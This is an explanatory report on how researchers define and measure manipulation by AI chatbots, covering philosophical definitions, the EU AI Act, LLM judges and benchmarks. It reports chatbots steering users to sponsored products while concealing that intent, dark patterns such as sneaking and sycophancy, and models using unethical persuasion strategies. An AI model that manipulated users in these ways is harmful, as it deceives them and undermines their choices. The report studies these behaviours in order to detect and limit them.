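# Measuring Manipulation in AI-Generated Persuasion

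## Background: persuasive AI and scores for manipulation

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can change what people believe and choose. Much of this influence is harmless, and some is useful, such as when a chatbot persuades a smoker to quit. Measuring manipulation means separating this ordinary influence from influence that works by interfering with a person's reasoning. The more ambitious proposals also give a score, such as an 80% probability that a message is manipulative.

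Experiments have established that AI models can persuade people. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes one of the largest, in which more than 42,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with 19 different models. Compared with a control group, their attitudes moved by about 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. A conversation moved people 41% to 52% further than a single static message did, and models that included more facts in their answers were more persuasive. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, doubts that such results carry over in full to ordinary life, where a persuader first has to get someone's attention. The 10-point shift also doesn't distinguish participants who learned something relevant from those who fell for a trick.

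### Persuasion and its neighbours

Most measurement studies use "persuasion" broadly, to mean any attempt to change a person's beliefs or behaviour by communication. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts and sound reasons, which the other person can examine and reject. Simon reserves the word "persuasion" for the rational kind and contrasts it with manipulation, whereas the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats manipulation as one kind of persuasion. The broad sense is more convenient for measurement because an experiment can detect a change of mind without establishing how it came about.

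Manipulation is, provisionally, influence that works by bypassing or corrupting a person's reasoning. A guilt trip is an everyday example. Philosophers dispute the exact definition, and a minority doubt that there is a single definition.

Deception means deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief. Akbulut and colleagues count it as a special case of manipulation. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which deals with AI agents that influence one another, puts it in a separate category, partly because deceiving a target requires the separate skill of working out what the target cannot check.

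Coercion changes a person's options but not how they reason. A threat makes refusing worse, and someone who hands a wallet to a robber may have reasoned perfectly well. Nudging changes the setting in which people choose without removing any options, as when a cafeteria manager puts the fruit at eye level. The line between nudging and manipulation is unsettled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes a surgeon who mentions a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% fatality rate, knowing that this makes patients more likely to agree to the operation.

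Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, describes manipulation in relation to three of these neighbouring concepts: rational persuasion, deception and coercion. Real conversations mix them. Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on research at the UK's AI Security Institute, adds "relationship-seeking", output that encourages users to treat the system as a social partner. Gausen points out that a system could lie to win a user over and then use the rapport to persuade.

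### Three test messages

Three invented messages make the difficulty concrete. The first two concern a water filter.

Message A comes from a shop: "You say your children come first, so why are they still drinking unfiltered water? Order tonight. This price ends at midnight." The price does not end at midnight, and the shop has charged it for months.

In Message B, an AI shopping assistant replies to a user who asked which filter to buy: "The Brook removes 99% of lead, fits under a standard sink and has a ten-year guarantee." All of this is true, but the assistant leaves out that a cheaper filter in the same shop matches the Brook on all three points, and that the assistant's operator earns a commission on every Brook sold.

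Message C comes from a bank: "Criminals are ringing our customers and posing as our fraud team. Some victims have lost their life savings in one call. If anyone asks you to move money to a 'safe account', hang up." The fraud and the losses are real, and the advice is sound.

Message A is easy to classify because it contains two manipulative cues, which are recognisable features of wording that researchers count as signs of manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues track eight such cues, including the appeals to guilt and false urgency in message A. Their list also includes appeals to fear, so message C could be counted as manipulative too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that graphic portrayals of the dangers of smoking are not obviously manipulative even when they tell people nothing new, and message C gives people a good deal of new information. Whether C is counted therefore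 depends on how the cue's definition treats fear that fits the facts.

Message B is plausible and has no suspicious wording. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a real catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles counted as sponsored. When an ordinary search page moved sponsored titles up the list, 22.4% of participants picked one, roughly what chance would give. When the researchers instructed a chatbot to steer people towards those titles, 61.2% picked one, and only 22.3% of that group reported noticing any bias. When they also told the chatbot to conceal its intent, 40.7% still chose a sponsored book and 14.6% reported noticing bias.

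The chatbots seldom invented facts. The tactics most strongly associated with a sponsored choice were caveats about the other books and perfunctory descriptions of them. These tactics resemble message B, but most of the chatbots also praised the sponsored titles lavishly. Because the sponsored titles were random, the steering could match a reader's interests only by chance.

### Classifiers, LLM judges and reference labels

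A classifier, such as a spam filter, is a program that takes an item, such as a piece of text, and returns a category or a score. Developers commonly build one from a large set of examples that people have already sorted. For example, Perspective API, a free service for filtering online comments, scores text for toxicity, though not for manipulation. According to Perspective API's *Using machine learning to reduce toxicity online*, the percentage represents the likelihood that someone will perceive the text as toxic. It does not measure what the writer intended or whether the comment hurt anyone. A manipulation score would need an equally definite statement of what it predicts.

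An LLM judge does the same job using a general-purpose language model. Researchers write instructions that define what to look for, often add a few worked examples, and have the model label or score each text. Akbulut and colleagues used such a judge to find their eight cues in chatbot replies. To check the judge, they assembled 499 replies from 271 conversations and collected 5,401 annotations from crowd workers, plus others from experts and their own team.

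Researchers check a score against an answer called the reference label. For a program that reads medical scans, the reference label might come from a later biopsy. For manipulation, it usually comes from human opinion, so a judge that matches the labels has shown that it can reproduce those people's opinions. Those opinions may be based on too little information. Raters who see only the text of message B have nothing to object to, since an honest assistant could have written the same sentence. If they also saw the commission agreement, many might change their label even though the message was the same.

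Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. If a forecaster announces an 80% chance of rain on a hundred different days and it rains on about eighty of them, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. A forecaster who sees rain on only fifty of those days is overconfident. One day isn't enough to judge calibration, because a dry day should follow an 80% forecast one time in five. A well-calibrated forecast can also be uninformative. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

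By the same test, about 80% of the messages that a judge scores at 80% should be manipulative. People can observe whether it rained, but whether a message counts as manipulative depends on the reference label. A judge could be well calibrated against crowd workers' opinions of the wording and badly calibrated against the opinions of people who know about the commission.

### Who wants a number, and for what

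Developers want to know what a model might do before they release it. King (2026), writing for Google DeepMind in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, contrasts a model that gives someone the facts for a good healthcare decision with one that uses fear to push them into a bad one. The company's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists harmful manipulation among the capabilities open to misuse, alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A verdict on one message is of little use to a developer, who needs rates. Propensity is how often the model produces manipulative cues under given conditions, such as with or without an instruction to manipulate. Efficacy is how much contact with the model changes people's beliefs or behaviour compared with a control group. Akbulut and colleagues measured both in nine studies with 10,101 participants. They argue that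 developers should count attempts whether or not they succeed, partly because the model's behaviour is what a developer can reliably capture before release.

Regulators tend to focus on harm. The EU's AI Act, for example, prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Counting guilt appeals does not establish that significant harm occurred or is likely, and researchers cannot ethically inflict it on volunteers. Akbulut and colleagues used mild substitutes for such harm, such as whether participants would give up part of a small bonus. A regulator would therefore need either evidence from actual use or a good argument for extrapolating from the laboratory. It might also need to examine how the product is set up. Salvi and colleagues suggest independent audits of system prompts, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model.

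A platform that filters content needs a score for every item, quickly, and often has little to go on besides the text. Perspective API offers toxicity scores to help moderators review comments and readers filter them, though its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service. The two kinds of error do different harm. If the platform passes message A, some people may buy a water filter they did not want. If it blocks message C, customers go without a warning that could have saved their money. How far a flag can be trusted depends heavily on the base rate, meaning the fraction of all items that are manipulative. If one message in a thousand is manipulative and the platform wrongly flags one honest message in a hundred, it will raise about ten false alarms for each manipulative message, even if it catches every manipulative one.

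Users want a warning during the conversation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built an interface that tags manipulative tactics in a chatbot's replies, explains them and names the hidden incentives they may serve. They had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective, some with the interface and some without. Those with the interface shifted their beliefs towards the chatbot's objective 78% less. The result is encouraging, but every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment could not show how the warnings affect trust in an honest one. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that poorly calibrated warnings may make people too sceptical of AI-mediated information in general.

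The content of a warning also seems to matter. In the bookshop experiment, a "Sponsored" label and an explicit notice lowered the share of people choosing sponsored titles only from 61.2% to 55.5%, which was not a statistically significant difference. The two experiments differ too much to compare directly, but Salvi and colleagues suspect that people learned from the label that a product was sponsored without becoming able to recognise the chatbot's arguments as persuasion. Someone reading message B would need to be told about the commission and the cheaper filter, because neither can be discovered by analysing the sentence itself.

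### Wording, effect and hidden aim

Researchers have taken three main approaches to measurement. One is to count manipulative cues in the wording. This takes few enough resources to repeat for every new model, and it can be done before the public encounters the system. It catches message A, misses message B, and may wrongly flag message C.

Another approach is to measure the effect on people, ideally by assigning them at random to talk to the model or not. Gausen regards such trials as the gold standard because influence depends on who the user is, how long the exchange lasts and where it takes place, which a transcript alone cannot capture. A trial would detect message B if buyers shifted towards the Brook. It would also detect message C, perhaps more strongly, since a good fraud warning ought to change behaviour. It would not detect message A if nobody fell for it.

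The remaining approach is to look for a hidden aim, a goal that the system pursues in the conversation without telling the user. Smith and colleagues define AI manipulation this way. Under this definition, message B is clearly manipulative and message C is not. Message A is harder to classify because everyone knows that a shop wants to sell, but this one conceals that its deadline is false. The definition is hard to apply in practice because an aim may be in instructions that outsiders cannot read, or may have emerged from training without anybody writing it down.

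The choice of method depends partly on what counts as manipulation, and people disagree about that. They disagree about whether a failed attempt counts, whether a message made up entirely of true statements can manipulate someone, and whether a hidden aim matters if the person comes to no harm. The last question would arise if the cheaper filter did not exist and the Brook was the best one for this buyer. The assistant would have sent the same message and concealed the same commission, but the buyer would have ended up with the right filter.

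## What makes influence manipulative: the rival definitions

If the Brook really is the best filter for this buyer, and the assistant hides only its commission, whether the assistant is manipulating the buyer depends on whether manipulation lies in the buyer's reasoning, in what the buyer doesn't know, in the motives behind the message, or in the result. Philosophers have built definitions on each of these. They test them mainly by counterexample, looking for a case that seems manipulative but that the definition excludes, or a harmless case that it includes. This method relies on intuitions, and Jongepier and Klenk (2022) warn in *Online manipulation* that these may be peculiar to philosophers from rich Western societies. The counterexamples are still useful, because each describes a kind of message that a test built on the definition would probably get wrong.

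### Bypassing or subverting reason

Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning explains how it differs from rational persuasion. Subliminal advertising would be a perfect example if it worked as well as its reputation suggests. But few everyday tactics work like that. Someone who gives in to a guilt trip has usually thought about the decision, and the guilt was part of the thinking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "bypassing" leaves out most ordinary manipulation if taken literally, but if it covers every non-rational influence, then dressing up for a job interview is manipulative.

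Defenders can reply that reason includes fitting emotions, so a frightening but accurate warning counts as rational persuasion. This is a sensible way to classify the bank's message C, but defenders must then explain which emotions are fitting, which is close to the question they started with.

They can also say that manipulation damages reasoning instead of avoiding it. In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) considers several meanings of "damage", each wider than the last. One is that the manipulator creates a state of mind in which people can't think clearly, as when officials frighten the public before proposing a security law. But a manipulator can also exploit an existing bias. In one of Gorin's cases, a very ill 90-year-old insists on a scarce treatment that her doctor has no intention of giving her. The doctor truthfully quotes its low fatality rate instead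 of its high survival rate, and she decides against it without panicking, even though that choice goes against her own priorities.

Perhaps damaging people's reasoning means preventing it from serving their own aims. Gorin offers a counterexample in which Jacques believes that life would be worthless without God. A cousin who stands to inherit from him shows him the best arguments for atheism, and Jacques, reasoning consistently from his own beliefs, takes his life. One could object that Jacques's reasoning did fail, because he had no good reason to die, whatever he believed.

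In Gorin's last cases, the manipulator therefore uses only good reasons. Someone plans to tell an outrageous lie in two months and prepares the victim by giving only sensible advice and sound arguments, but has to leave the country before telling it. The victim has gained true beliefs and had good grounds for trust, but would reasonably complain of having been manipulated if they found the plan in a diary. In a parallel case, a politician who cares only about global warming argues well for popular and correct policies, purely to win office. Gorin concludes that manipulators care whether a reason works, not whether it is good, and that good reasons sometimes work best.

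A defender could say that the liar was only preparing to manipulate, and that the politician concealed what mattered most to her, so the cases are persuasive but not decisive. Massimo Renzo concedes part of the point in his more recent version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. On his account, manipulators use people's ability to respond to reasons to make them fall short, either by doing the wrong thing or by doing the right thing for the wrong reason. Even this doesn't obviously cover the liar's victim, who trusted for the right reasons. If Gorin is right, a transcript containing only sound arguments could still record manipulation.

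### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. People can't examine an influence they don't notice, which explains why manipulation seems to threaten their control over their own decisions. The definition also fits message B, whose reader can't easily learn about the commission.

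Guilt trips are a problem for the view that manipulation must be hidden. Barnhill, in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, imagines a father who wants his daughter Janice to cancel a holiday in Brazil to save money. He tells her repeatedly that her parents will be sick with fear. Janice may know exactly what he is doing, feel guilty anyway, and cancel. Noggle (2021) points out in *Manipulation in Politics* that nagging and peer pressure are just as visible.

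Jongepier and Klenk set out several replies. Supporters could reclassify open pressure as coercion, though this seems strained for Janice, who can still go to Brazil on the same terms as before. They could require only that the manipulator intends the influence to stay hidden, which covers failed concealment but not a father who doesn't care whether Janice notices. Or they could distinguish knowing about an influence in general from noticing it at the time. A person may know that a social media feed is designed to hold their attention and still scroll for an hour without noticing its effect. This last reply is the most promising for chatbots, but it makes the definition harder to apply, since a user's general knowledge that "these things try to sell you stuff" would no longer settle whether the influence was hidden.

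### Trickery

In 1996 Robert Noggle proposed that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. Beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters, and emotions should suit the situation. Iago, for example, manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs and baseless jealousy. Noggle uses the ideals that the influencer thinks apply to the target, so someone who spreads panic while sincerely believing it is warranted is not a manipulator. Other philosophers prefer an objective standard, under which that person might be one.

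Trickery accounts deal well with emotion. Barnhill contrasts Janice's holiday with a case in which Janice has embezzled money and her father tells her this was wrong. She feels guilty and returns it. The father appeals to guilt in both cases, but he thinks the guilt is excessive only in the holiday case. Simply counting guilt appeals would miss this difference.

Barnhill accepts most of Noggle's theory but thinks it covers too much. In one invented case, an adviser gets a president to approve torture and an invasion by pointing out that looking tough will win him re-election. The adviser knows the president is being disgracefully selfish, but this seems to be ordinary, if appalling, political advice rather than manipulation. Barnhill therefore adds that the target must fall short in a way that is typically against their own interest, or likely to be so in the circumstances. The word "typically"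 allows the definition to include a nurse who flirts with a stubborn patient to make him take his heart medicine, which Barnhill counts as manipulation even though it does him good.

Two of Barnhill's other changes to Noggle's definition matter for measurement. Barnhill counts only influence that succeeds, whereas Noggle also includes failed attempts. Barnhill also excludes plain lying, but admits that this may look ad hoc.

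Emotional blackmail is a difficult case for both versions. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk describes a husband who cooks badly and tells his wife he will hurt himself unless she eats the food. He needn't want her to believe anything false, and her alarm would be appropriate. Klenk also mentions a cafeteria manager who arranges the food so that pupils choose healthier meals, without intending to make them think less well.

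Noggle replied in 2025 with a broader theory that manipulation works by inducing a mistake. On this view, pressure makes people act against their better judgement, which is a mistake even if all their beliefs are true. This is plausible for a parent worn down by nagging. It is less plausible for the wife at the dinner table, since she may judge that eating a bad meal is better than letting her husband hurt himself.

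### Pressure, and definitions with an "or"

Another approach starts from such cases. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that refusing a drug will upset the doctor. The patient is not convinced and could refuse, but refusing would be awkward. On this view, manipulation lies between persuasion, which applies no pressure, and coercion, which applies so much that refusing is hardly an option. This definition fits nagging, sulking and emotional blackmail, and the guilt appeal in message A.

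Message B applies no pressure, and neither does quietly misdirecting someone. Most philosophers who write about pressure accept this because they regard it as only one form of manipulation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. This view leads naturally to a disjunctive definition, which joins alternatives with "or". In 1978, Joel Rudinow proposed that manipulation works by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness of the target. Under his definition, pressure counts if the manipulator aims it at a weakness that should make the target unable to resist.

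Disjunctive definitions cover more cases than their rivals, but they don't explain why deception and pressure belong together. Perhaps nothing unites them. Felicia Ackerman argues that no single feature is necessary or sufficient for manipulation. Cohen similarly treats manipulation as a cluster concept with no sharp boundary, in which cases resemble the clearest examples to varying degrees. If that is right, a yes-or-no label imposes a cut-off on something that comes in degrees. Cass Sunstein is also sceptical of a precise definition but thinks an approximate one is enough for the law, provided it picks out the forms that governments should regulate.

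### Carelessness about reasons

Klenk explains all these cases in the same way: manipulators are careless about whether their influence helps people see the reasons for a belief or action. They choose whatever method works, while a persuader chooses a method because it helps the other person recognise those reasons.

On Klenk's account, influence is manipulative unless both the chosen method reveals reasons and the influencer would have switched methods if it had not. Revealing reasons does not require a formal argument, since a picture or a display of emotion can also help someone respond to what matters. The blackmailing husband and the cafeteria manager both fail this test, as does a politician who gives excellent arguments for protecting the environment but would have used anything else that won votes. The account therefore covers cases like Gorin's, in which good reasons serve as mere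 tools.

Klenk's account is broad enough to count some honest advertising as manipulation. Suppose an advertiser lists a medicine's true benefits on a poster because honest posters sell best, but would have used a meaningless cartoon if cartoons sold better. This is manipulation by Klenk's conditions, but an identical poster by a more scrupulous colleague is not. Klenk can accept this result because the account does not treat manipulation as always wrong. Lovers manipulate each other, parents manipulate small children, and often nobody has grounds for complaint. The breadth is still a problem for a moderator, who could learn that a message was manipulative in this sense without knowing whether anything was wrong with it.

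Klenk suggests that researchers could use causal models to study the counterfactual question. They would test whether an influencer's choice of method depends on the method revealing reasons. This is hard to do with a person, who can't have the same conversation twice. Researchers can at least rerun a language model's conversation with different facts, and methods for uncovering undisclosed goals do this.

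### Selective truth

Manipulation by omission is relevant here because Message B is made up of true statements. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, describes Anna, who is discussing abortion with Bob. She knows some facts about fetal development that Bob would take as evidence against her pro-choice position. She thinks he would be wrong to do so, and doesn't mention them.

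Breakey calls this "rational manipulation" and gives five conditions for it. The persuader (1) is trying to establish a conclusion, (2) sincerely believes it to be true and justified, (3) knows of accurate information that the listener might count against it, and (4) deliberately withholds that information for fear that it would mislead the listener, who (5) has no compelling reason to expect the omission. The persuader's arguments may be sound, but Breakey thinks the practice usually wrongs the listener, because the listener would not have agreed to it and the persuader has pre-empted the listener's judgement.

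The original message B probably doesn't meet the sincerity condition, because a cheaper filter matches the Brook on every point mentioned and the assistant has no evident reason to think the Brook is the better buy. This doesn't excuse the message, since Breakey says that arguments outside the definition may be wrong for the same reasons. The definition is a better fit for the version in which the Brook is the best filter, because there the operator might honestly think, "It's the right filter, and mentioning our commission would only put people off."

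Whether a one-sided case is manipulative then depends on what the listener expects. People expect one from a salesperson and can allow for it, but they may not expect one from an assistant that answers a neutral question in a neutral tone. Breakey also accepts that a speaker with limited space can put the best arguments first without being manipulative, but this excuse is weaker in a long conversation. A chatbot can seldom rely on it, because it can produce another paragraph on request.

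### Systems without intentions

All these definitions were first developed to describe manipulation between people, and most philosophers assume that a manipulator has intentions. Jongepier and Klenk distinguish two versions of this assumption. The general version requires that the manipulator be capable of acting intentionally, while the specific version requires a particular intention, such as the aim, in Noggle's account, of making someone fall short of an ideal.

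The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers an algorithm that tries out variations of a website and keeps those that increase purchases. The algorithm could easily settle on a design that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen it. One could conclude that manipulation requires no intention, or that the algorithm doesn't manipulate anyone. Some philosophers say instead that it manipulates in a looser sense. Others attribute the manipulation to designers who took too little care to prevent it.

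The choice of definition narrows these options. A definition based only on damaged reasoning or hidden influence can include such an algorithm if it doesn't require intention, although Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum do require it. Noggle's 1996 theory excludes any system that has no view of what people ought to believe or feel. Pressure could in principle come from anything that makes people worse off if they refuse.

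Klenk's account seems the easiest to apply to AI systems because it allows unintentional manipulation, but taken literally it may be too broad. If a system can't care about anything, all of its influence is careless, and it would manipulate people even by sending them message C. A more workable version would test whether the system's choice of messages depends on their revealing reasons, which requires no feeling of concern. Message B is easier to classify as manipulative, since a human operator arranged the commission and could have intended the steering. This reasoning doesn't apply if the steering emerged from training without anyone wanting it.

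### Process harm and outcome harm

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper, avoids much of this difficulty by defining manipulative outputs rather than manipulators. An output is manipulative if it meets three conditions. It is likely to shape, reinforce or change what people believe, prefer or do; it does so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information; and it does so in ways likely to weaken people's autonomy or the quality or integrity of their decision-making. The definition doesn't require intent, and because the effects need only be likely, it doesn't require the manipulation to succeed.

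The definition comes with a distinction between process harm and outcome harm. Process harm is done by the way someone was influenced, whatever happens next. Outcome harm results from the changed belief or action. Rational persuasion, as El-Sayed and colleagues define it, causes no process harm but can still end badly. For example, someone might have excellent reasons for giving a child a nutritious meal but not know that the child is allergic to an ingredient. Manipulation always involves process harm and may also cause outcome harm.

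El-Sayed and colleagues concentrate on process partly because outcomes depend heavily on the person. Advice to count calories, for example, may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. They also argue that process is easier to act on because fewer outside causes interfere. These are good practical arguments. El-Sayed and colleagues also claim that there is widespread consensus against the process harms of manipulation, but this is more doubtful. Cohen denies that manipulation is even typically bad, and Sarah Buss argues that when it is wrong, the reason has little to do with autonomy.

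Akbulut and colleagues based their experiments on this definition, using propensity as a proxy for process harm and efficacy as a proxy for outcome harm. Their own description of manipulation adds that it subverts reasoning "deliberately". Counting cues can't establish whether manipulation is deliberate, so their measurements are closer to the 2024 definition than to their own wording.

### The legal definitions

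EU law puts far more weight on outcomes. *Article 5* of the AI Act bans an AI system from the market, and from use, if several things are true together:

- It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Their objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- People thereby take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
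- This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

An amendment added the words "or effect". According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the change was meant to extend the ban to harmful distortions of behaviour that nobody intended. However, the description of the techniques still includes the word "purposefully", so the text does not drop intention entirely.

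The law firm Freshfields reports that the European Commission's guidelines interpret significant harm as including physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. They also cover practices whose distorting effects are only likely, so a regulator need not wait until someone has been harmed. Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising that complies with the law, are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

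The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also covers harmful manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues read both the Code and the AI Act as defining it primarily by harmful outcomes. Their own approach deliberately includes lesser harms, partly because small losses to individuals could add up to a large loss for society. A developer could therefore find a lot of manipulation, by Google DeepMind's definition, in a product that Article 5 of the Act permits.

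### Verdicts on the three messages

The table applies each definition to the messages as described in the background section, assuming all the facts are known. Where the philosophers disagree about details, it uses the most natural reading.

| Definition | Message A: guilt and a false deadline | Message B: true but selective | Message C: accurate fraud warning | What a rater must know besides the wording |
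|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing or subverting reason | Yes, if subverting is enough | Disputed: the buyer reasons well from incomplete facts | No, if fitting fear counts as rational | Truth; how the reader reached the decision |
| Hidden influence | Yes for the deadline, no for the open appeal to guilt | Yes | No | Context: what the reader knows or could easily find out |
| Trickery (Noggle, 1996) | Yes | Yes, if the sender meant to leave a false impression | No | Intent: what the sender thought true or fitting |
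| Trickery as refined by Barnhill | Yes, if the guilt works; the false deadline alone is a plain lie | Yes, if it works | No | Intent, outcome and the reader's interests |
| Pressure short of coercion | Yes | No | No: the danger comes from the criminals, not from the bank | Context: how costly it is to refuse, and who imposes the cost |
| Disjunctive (Rudinow) | Yes | Yes, if the omission was deceptive | No | Truth and intent |
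| Carelessness (Klenk) | Yes | Yes, if any message that sold a Brook would have done | No, if the bank chose it to show people the danger | Intent: what the sender would have done otherwise |
| Rational manipulation (Breakey) | No: this is not selective truth | Probably not, for want of sincerity | No | Intent; what was left out; what the reader expected |
| Process definition (El-Sayed and colleagues) | Yes | Probably: they list cherry-picking among the features that aid persuasion | No | Truth and context |
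| *Article 5* of the AI Act | Unlikely: the loss is small, and an AI system must be involved | Unlikely, for want of significant harm | No | Outcome, actual or likely; effect on the decision |

Message C gets the same label throughout the table only on the assumption that the fraud is real and the bank is sincere. If the bank had invented the fraud to frighten customers into buying a security product, most of those labels would change even though the wording stayed the same. If the price in Message A really does end at midnight, the message has no hidden element and is just an open appeal to guilt.

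The verdict on message B is the least stable. Only the pressure account can be applied to the sentence alone, and under it the message is not manipulative. Telling the buyer about the commission would weaken the case for hidden influence, but the message could still leave the buyer with the false belief that no cheaper filter was as good. Two raters might therefore disagree about message B because they use different definitions, or because they use the same definition but have different information.

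If the Brook is the best filter, Article 5 is even less likely to apply. Under Noggle's theory, whether the recommendation was manipulative then depends on whether the operator thought the buyer should consider the commission. For Klenk, the quality of the filter makes no difference. If the assistant would have recommended the Brook in the same words whatever the alternatives, it was careless about the buyer's reasons, and the buyer got the best filter by luck.

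## Measuring manipulation from the wording of a message

Most of these definitions depend on facts that a message doesn't contain, such as what its sender intended or what its reader already knew. Many researchers score the wording anyway by counting manipulative cues.

### The case for scoring text

Scoring text costs little, and developers can do it before they release a model. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 situations each, using another language model instead of recruited people to play the user. Simulation also allows harsher tests. Akbulut and colleagues could push their model to behave worse than would have been acceptable with volunteers.

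Other people can check a score that comes from the wording. Someone who thinks a flagged sentence is harmless can compare it with the definition of the cue and say where the scorer went wrong. The warning interface that Smith and colleagues built allows this kind of check by highlighting the suspicious words and naming one of 17 tactics, such as flattery or scarcity. One of the 12 people who tried an early version had sensed that the chatbot "was trying to push me, but I didn't know how", and said that the tags made this more apparent.

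There is also a moral argument for judging a message by its wording. If a customer sees through the false deadline in message A and closes the page, the shop has still tried to trick them. El-Sayed and colleagues' idea of process harm covers such cases. The same attempt may also work on a customer who is tired or anxious, so a developer has a reason to correct it either way. But this argument only holds if the wording is manipulative, and finding a technique on a list doesn't establish that.

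### From a list of techniques to a rate

Turning a list into a published figure takes several steps, and the choices made along the way affect the result. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) worked through most of these steps using film dialogue in *MentalManip*, and later projects use much of their method.

Researchers begin by choosing what to look for. Wang and colleagues listed 11 techniques, including intimidation and shaming, and five vulnerabilities that manipulators exploit. A technique that isn't on the list, such as not mentioning a cheaper alternative, won't show up in the results however common it is.

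Next, researchers need examples of manipulation. It is rare in ordinary conversation, so labelling random dialogues would mostly mean reading irrelevant ones. Wang and colleagues started with about 220,000 exchanges from 617 film scripts and picked out dialogues that resembled one of 175 key phrases, such as "nobody cares about me". They also had GPT-4 flag manipulative dialogues, but agreed with only 464 of the 1,378 flagged dialogues they checked. They then trained a small classifier on the corrected labels and used it to make a further selection.

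Manipulative dialogues outnumber the rest by more than two to one in the final set of 4,000, but filtering changed the mix, so this ratio can't be used to estimate how common manipulation is in films or in real life. Dialogues with familiar phrases were also more likely to be included, so subtler forms of manipulation are probably under-represented.

People then label the examples. Three students judged whether each dialogue contained manipulation and, if so, which techniques it used. Wang and colleagues published one version of the dataset with the majority's labels and another with only the 2,915 dialogues on which all three students agreed. The unanimous version has cleaner labels but leaves out the debatable dialogues, which are more than a quarter of the total. A detector will therefore tend to score higher on it than on messages that moderators disagree about.

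Once they have the labels, researchers can train a classifier or write instructions for an LLM judge. Wang and colleagues tried both. In their 2024 results, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 2 and a smaller model, RoBERTa, all did poorly, and extra training on datasets about toxic language and mental health didn't help. Those results are now mainly of historical interest, but the findings about the dialogues themselves have dated less. An emotion classifier found a similar mix of emotions in manipulative and ordinary dialogues, with joy and anger the most common in both, so a program can't find manipulation just by looking for hostility.

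Film dialogue follows dramatic conventions, so later teams looked for more natural speech. In *SELF-PERCEPT*, Khanna, Seth and colleagues (2025) used 220 group conversations from the reality show *Survivor*, about half of them manipulative. When they asked GPT-4o directly which of 11 techniques each conversation contained, its accuracy was 27%. This rose to 42% when they had the model first list what people said and did, including any mismatch between the two, and then infer their attitudes. Newer models would probably do better, but the improvement suggests that some of the evidence of manipulation is in how well a person's words match their behaviour. *Survivor* is still an unusual sample of conversation, because its contestants scheme against one another for a prize.

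Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection via Data Augmentation*, collected 5,000 dialogues from unscripted web videos. They noticed that language models have trouble explaining why a dialogue is not manipulative. In one example, the explanation was that the dialogue contained no emotional appeal, ambiguous language or gaslighting (making people doubt their own memory or perception). Message B would be judged not manipulative for the same reasons.

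Gao and colleagues had a large model write faulty explanations and then criticise them, and used the criticisms to help train a smaller model. Together, the criticisms and extra synthetic dialogues improved accuracy by 14.0% over the best alternative they tried.

Finally, researchers turn the labels into a rate, which requires deciding what to count. If a chatbot makes one guilt appeal in a conversation of ten replies, 10% of its replies contain a manipulative cue, but 100% of its conversations do. Some studies instead report an average score for how intense the manipulation was.

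### What the chatbot benchmarks found

Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built *DarkBench*, a benchmark, or standard set of tests that researchers can run on many models. Its 660 prompts are designed to provoke "dark patterns", a term from web design for features that steer users against their own intentions. The team tested 14 models, all since replaced by newer ones, and found a dark pattern in 48% of responses on average, with individual models ranging from 30% to 61%. The most common pattern, at 79%, was "sneaking", or changing the meaning of a text the user had asked the model to summarise or rephrase. Sycophancy, which here meant being even slightly dishonest to reinforce what the user already believed, appeared in 13%.

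The prompts were designed to elicit dark patterns, so ordinary users would have encountered them less than half the time. One of the six categories covers harmful content that the user asks for, such as an article praising starvation diets, which has little to do with manipulating the user. Leaving this category out would lower the average only slightly, to about 47%.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader*, studied whole conversations. In their benchmark, PersuSafety, one model plays the persuader and another plays the target. The benchmark contains 472 tasks with harmful goals, such as financial scams, and 100 with neutral ones. An LLM judge scores each conversation for 15 unethical strategies. Of the eight models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was best at refusing harmful tasks, but it made heavy use of unethical strategies in the tasks it accepted.

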